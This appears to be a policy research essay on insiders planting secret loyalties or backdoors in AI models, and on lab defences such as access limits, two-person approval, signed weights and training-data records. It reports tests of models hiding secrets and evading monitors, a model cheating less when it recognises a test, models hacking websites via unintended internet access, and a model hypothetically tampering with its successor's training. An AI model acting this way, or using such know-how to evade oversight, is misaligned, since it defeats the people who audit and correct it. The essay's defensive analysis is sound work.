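A model that had to reason about its hidden loyalty might reveal it, and Anthropic's models have done badly on tests of secrecy. In one test, the model is given a password and must not disclose it, even in its written reasoning, during more than 100 turns of questioning by an investigator. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of the results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 still kept the secret about 20% of the time at 120 turns, while Mythos Preview's rate was close to 0% by turn 60 to 80. In another test, the model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When its reasoning was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

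Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. That is encouraging about loyalties that require planning. It is weaker evidence about planted behaviour in general, because the tests put the secret in the prompt, which Anthropic accepts may make secrets unrealistically hard to keep. An insider who trains a loyalty into the weights puts nothing in the prompt. Lamerton and Roger's Qwen models never revealed their loyalty to a scripted audit that lacked the principal's name, though they were far less capable than any recent Claude.

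The August report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to an online summary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the company reasons that it would be difficult to insert a capable backdoor that evades detection, and that people act out of self-interest and so are unlikely to want a catastrophe. Yet in February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 said the company expected narrow bad behaviours, such as backdoors from intentional data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV. In April the company added that it could not definitively rule out such poisoning.

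These positions are compatible if Anthropic expects few people to try and most of them to fail. But in that case the low rating depends heavily on a judgement about motives, which no audit can test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that the low rating is correct but says the reasoning overlooks the possibility that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. For example, an executive could do this while trying to make a model favour the company.

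Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it supposes. He notes that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company discovered this only in a later review. The August report's claims have had little outside checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the part on misalignment but is based only on the report itself.

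### Planted and emergent deception

Most research on deceptive AI concerns *emergent deception*, which arises in training without anyone intending it. Planted deception could be harder to find because someone has designed it to escape detection. The attacker can make the model misbehave only under a rare condition, train it to behave well in similar situations, and adjust it until it passes the lab's own audits. Anthropic expects that, at current levels of capability, the most concerning forms of deception would leave detectable signs in the training data.

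Planting a loyalty in a model can leave evidence in the lab's data and logs. If the attackers need an AI agent's help, they have to tell it what they want, and the lab can read those instructions. They will probably also want a way to check that the model has acquired the loyalty, and investigators who discovered the check could use it too. Defenders could also copy a known method of planting loyalties and study what it does to a model's internals, though it may not leave a recognisable trace.

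The threat of punishment can also deter an attacker, and a lab that catches and dismisses an employee can retrain the model without them, though a foreign intelligence service may try again through someone else. These advantages depend on records the attacker cannot alter and on limits to what any one insider can do.

If deception emerges from ordinary training, investigators have no culprit to catch and no list of likely principals to test, and retraining in the same way could produce it again. Labs that use similar methods might all have the problem, so comparing their models might reveal nothing. Planted loyalties are less likely to be shared across labs. A government that suspected one lab's model could give the same work to models from several labs and look for disagreements, if the other models were sound and capable enough to check the suspect one.

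The best reply is that accidental deception would probably first appear in clumsy forms in models too weak to hide it, which would give labs some warning. Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily make its models misaligned in coherent or subtle ways. But it ran those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability limits how far the finding applies.

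More capable models may also learn to recognise tests without anyone's help. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment that trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers described a task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that it was expected to behave well in the evaluation. When there was no sign of a reward or a grader, it still looked fairly well aligned. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test has some of the advantages of a human attacker who knows the lab's audits.

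A carefully planted loyalty is probably harder to find than emergent deception for an auditor who sees only the finished model, but probably easier for an investigator with complete training records, because someone must have done something to plant it. Planted and emergent behaviour are no longer clearly distinct if a model with goals of its own tampers with its successor's training. The successor's loyalty would then be planted, and the altered data might still be on record, but the threat of dismissal or prosecution would not have deterred the model that planted it.

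## How far labs defend against their own people

An audit of a finished model can miss a planted loyalty, so a lab also has to make one hard to plant and keep records that the culprit can't alter. RAND's security levels include a detailed list of measures against insiders. These measures were chosen to prevent theft, but several would also hinder tampering.

| RAND's measure | Effect on tampering |
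|---|---|
| Staff use the weights only through restricted software | Hinders direct edits to the stored file, but not harmful fine-tuning |
| Caps on how much data can leave | Almost none, because a tamperer sends data in |
| Fewer people with access | Helps if the limit covers training data and code as well as weights |
| Approval by at least two people | Helps if the rule covers datasets, prompts and deployment |
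| Logs that nobody can edit | Helps investigators afterwards, and may deter |
| Comparison of software with a secure reference copy | Catches altered software, but not poisoned data |
| Insider-threat programme | Could help with tampering as well as theft |

The limits on copying and output do the least to prevent tampering. RAND suggests letting trusted researchers fine-tune a model through an interface that hides the weights, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can teach it something harmful. Another option is a secure server where staff can run any code but output is limited to about 400 kilobytes an hour, though RAND suggests no similar limit on input.

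At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. A lab worried about tampering would also have to count people who never touch the weights, such as contractors who write training examples and engineers who maintain the data filters.

RAND's approval rule needs a similar extension. It requires two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this, but it doesn't mention training data. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay stops an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

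The insider-threat programme includes background checks for everyone, fresh screening every six months for people with sensitive access, and staff training on reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Tampering may give colleagues less to notice, because the insider doesn't have to take anything out of the lab.

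### What access limits achieve

Suppose that each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody knows the true rate. The chance of at least one malicious person is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, among 1,000 people and 5% among 50. Under a two-person rule, a harmful change needs two malicious people. The chance of having at least two is 26% among 1,000 people and about 0.1% among 50, so the rule works far better when few people have access.

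Recruitment by a state breaks the assumption of independence. If changes need two approvals, a state that has recruited one employee has a strong reason to recruit a second, and the first can suggest whom to approach. If one malicious person among the 50 meant a 20% chance of another, the risk would be about 1%, roughly eight times the independent figure. The state might not need a second recruit if a colleague approves changes without reading them.

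### Signed weights and training records

Banerjee and Aarne propose further measures against tampering itself. Ideally, hardware would enforce the signature check on the model in service. The lab would also keep training data in storage where nobody can overwrite a file, require several people to approve changes to a dataset, and log every filter it applies. For synthetic data, it would record which model wrote each example. It could also plant known-bad examples to check that nobody has sabotaged the filters.

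A tamper-proof record shows that nobody has changed the data since the lab recorded it, but not that the data was clean at the time. If an insider submits poisoned examples through the normal process, the record will preserve them too, though investigators could later find them and see who added them.

The training run itself is harder to record. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full audit trail would need a snapshot at every training step, which would probably cause major storage problems. A 2-terabyte model saved after each of 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes. They also suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it and check the result. Training isn't normally repeatable in this way, and they call for more research.

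### Davidson's three plans

In the January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson describes three situations a lab might be in:

- **Plan A:** The lab prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data.
- **Plan B:** The lab prevents swaps and audits the model, but doesn't track the data.
- **Plan C:** The lab only audits the model.

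Davidson suspected that frontier labs were at Plan C, though he gave no evidence about particular companies. Better auditing can't protect a lab that doesn't prevent swaps. Davidson also thought that, at the time, black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger's results make that look optimistic.

He thought labs would more likely than not reach Plan A before data poisoning could be truly catastrophic, because capable AI would speed up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrived within a few years, he thought labs would be more likely to have only Plan B, which he expected would eventually be insufficient.

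The clearest public evidence since then comes from Anthropic (2026), which reported in its safety roadmap in October 2026 that it had built a prototype to check whether the outputs of its live systems come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. While building the prototype, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems and models, which caught one harmless fault. This is progress towards Plan B, but a prototype does not yet prevent tampering reliably, and a check on the weights might also miss a changed prompt.

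There is less progress to report on Plan A. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and AI would search these records for concerning behaviour by people and other AI systems. The company has stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. That check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

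That is a sensible reason to drop a quality check, but weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. If a dataset held 250 poisoned documents, a random 1% sample would contain two or three on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognise them.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. These non-binding plans included approval by several people for access to model weights, mandatory code review, an insider-threat programme and simulated insider attacks (Anthropic, 2026). At that stage, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised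 insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, whatever their skill. Eight days after the amendment, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

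Critics objected that the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff. They also pointed out that criminals often get in using a hacked employee's access, so a lab that can't stop its own staff may not stop outside attackers either. Because of the timing, they suspected that Anthropic had weakened a requirement it couldn't meet, though they accepted that it might have complied throughout.

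The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the company's reasons for accepting a higher risk of theft. The weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through people bypassing the model's safeguards than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. For models that could automate junior research work, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves. These reasons don't address a human insider who alters a model.

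The excluded insiders still faced controls. Anthropic reported more than 100 new ones. To access weights, for example, employees had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Changes to the most sensitive code also needed a cryptographic signature. These controls could hinder tampering, but Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider.

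Another dispute concerned the cloud companies whose computers hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights can be no more secure than those companies are, and that Anthropic was probably exposed to corporate spies at those companies. Anthropic's side replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. One critic answered that, on this reading, "sophisticated insiders" would mean 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had assumed 50 to 100. The group's size also matters for tampering if any of those people can change what the machines run.

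In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments became recommendations, but Anthropic still promised at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic said it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that one company would find very hard to achieve alone, and that its original theory had only partly worked out.

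In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. A change in April partly addresses this objection. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on its policy, can now request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's current roadmap is broader than the 2025 security standard. The company wants to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of models and to be sure insiders haven't manipulated its training. These are still goals, and Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers.

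### Other labs and the law

The frameworks that other leading labs published in 2025 cover tampering in less detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April) lists possible controls, including limiting access to what each job requires and formally approving changes to systems. Both would help against an insider trying to alter a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September) recommends protection at about RAND's SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Both levels cover insiders, but DeepMind uses them to protect weights from theft.

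Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, would restrict the company's most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect the models against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI's Risk Management Framework said that the company's security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. That standard concerned theft, although xAI had blamed unauthorised changes for two public failures of Grok earlier that year. None of these four documents appears to promise a tamper-proof record of all training data.

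California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised "modification or transfer" by internal or external parties, but it sets no standard for how strong that security must be. Developers must also tell the state about unauthorised changes to weights, but only if the changes cause death or injury. The law protects some employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its own framework.

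The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must defend against insider threats and run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Outsiders have verified little of this. Anthropic said that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, and it holds several general security certifications. Those audits could show that sensible controls exist, but not that they would stop an employee from poisoning a dataset. There appears to be no published outside test of whether a human insider could secretly alter a frontier lab's model. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such tests, in which intelligence staff would attack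 the labs' infrastructure and private security companies would try to poison the labs' models.

### Disputes over stricter controls

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the number of people with access to weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their proposals would slow developers down, and say this is why companies don't adopt them.

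Anthropic's experience gives some support to both views. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had tested prototypes to measure the cost and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also reported that its stricter code reviews didn't significantly slow engineering, partly because Claude helps with routine reviews. However, using Claude this way gives attackers a reason to compromise it.

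Some measures are much more burdensome than others. Checking a signature before deployment, or asking two people to approve it, affects a fairly rare event, whereas recording every change to training data affects researchers' daily work. A lab could therefore do much of what Plan B requires without taking on the full burden of Plan A.

Executives are a harder problem because they can often override the controls or replace the people who run them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy settled any ambiguity in it. Staff could report violations anonymously, and reports about that officer could go to the board. At SL4, RAND wants staff to know how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example by contacting the FBI when a senior official is involved.

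A lab could go further by giving an outside body a copy of the logs and one of the keys needed to approve a model. The chief executive could then no longer authorise a deployment alone or erase the evidence. An executive might still persuade staff to poison the training data before anyone signs the model, so the outside body would also need the power to investigate.

Another concern is that vetting will turn into suspicion of foreign nationals. Citizenship is a poor test of loyalty, since RAND's examples of spies include Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, both American citizens who worked for US agencies. But RAND also cites Russia's threats against the families of Ukrainians to force them to spy, and a state can apply such pressure more easily to people whose relatives live within its reach. A lab could offer those employees confidential help, which might also make them more willing to report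 an approach.

Even a good screening test would mostly flag honest people. Suppose a test caught 80% of malicious employees and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. In a staff of 1,000 with one malicious person, it would flag about 50 honest people and have an 80% chance of flagging the malicious one. This is a reason to rely more on controls that limit what any employee can do, such as two-person approval.

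Aschenbrenner thought only a government could protect labs from a determined state. Governments have intelligence about foreign spies that companies lack. But officials who run a lab's security may also learn how to get round it, and secrecy rules could stop staff from revealing what they find. RAND's own examples give grounds for caution. In Operation Rubicon, American and West German intelligence secretly controlled a Swiss maker of encryption machines and rigged its products. RAND also notes that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret and exploit it.

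Governments can help labs without having the power to change a model. Officials could share intelligence, or attack a test copy of the lab's systems and report the results, while the lab and an independent body kept the signing keys. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and have the systems check one another's work. That would offer some protection against a single compromised lab, but less against a government that could pressure all of them.
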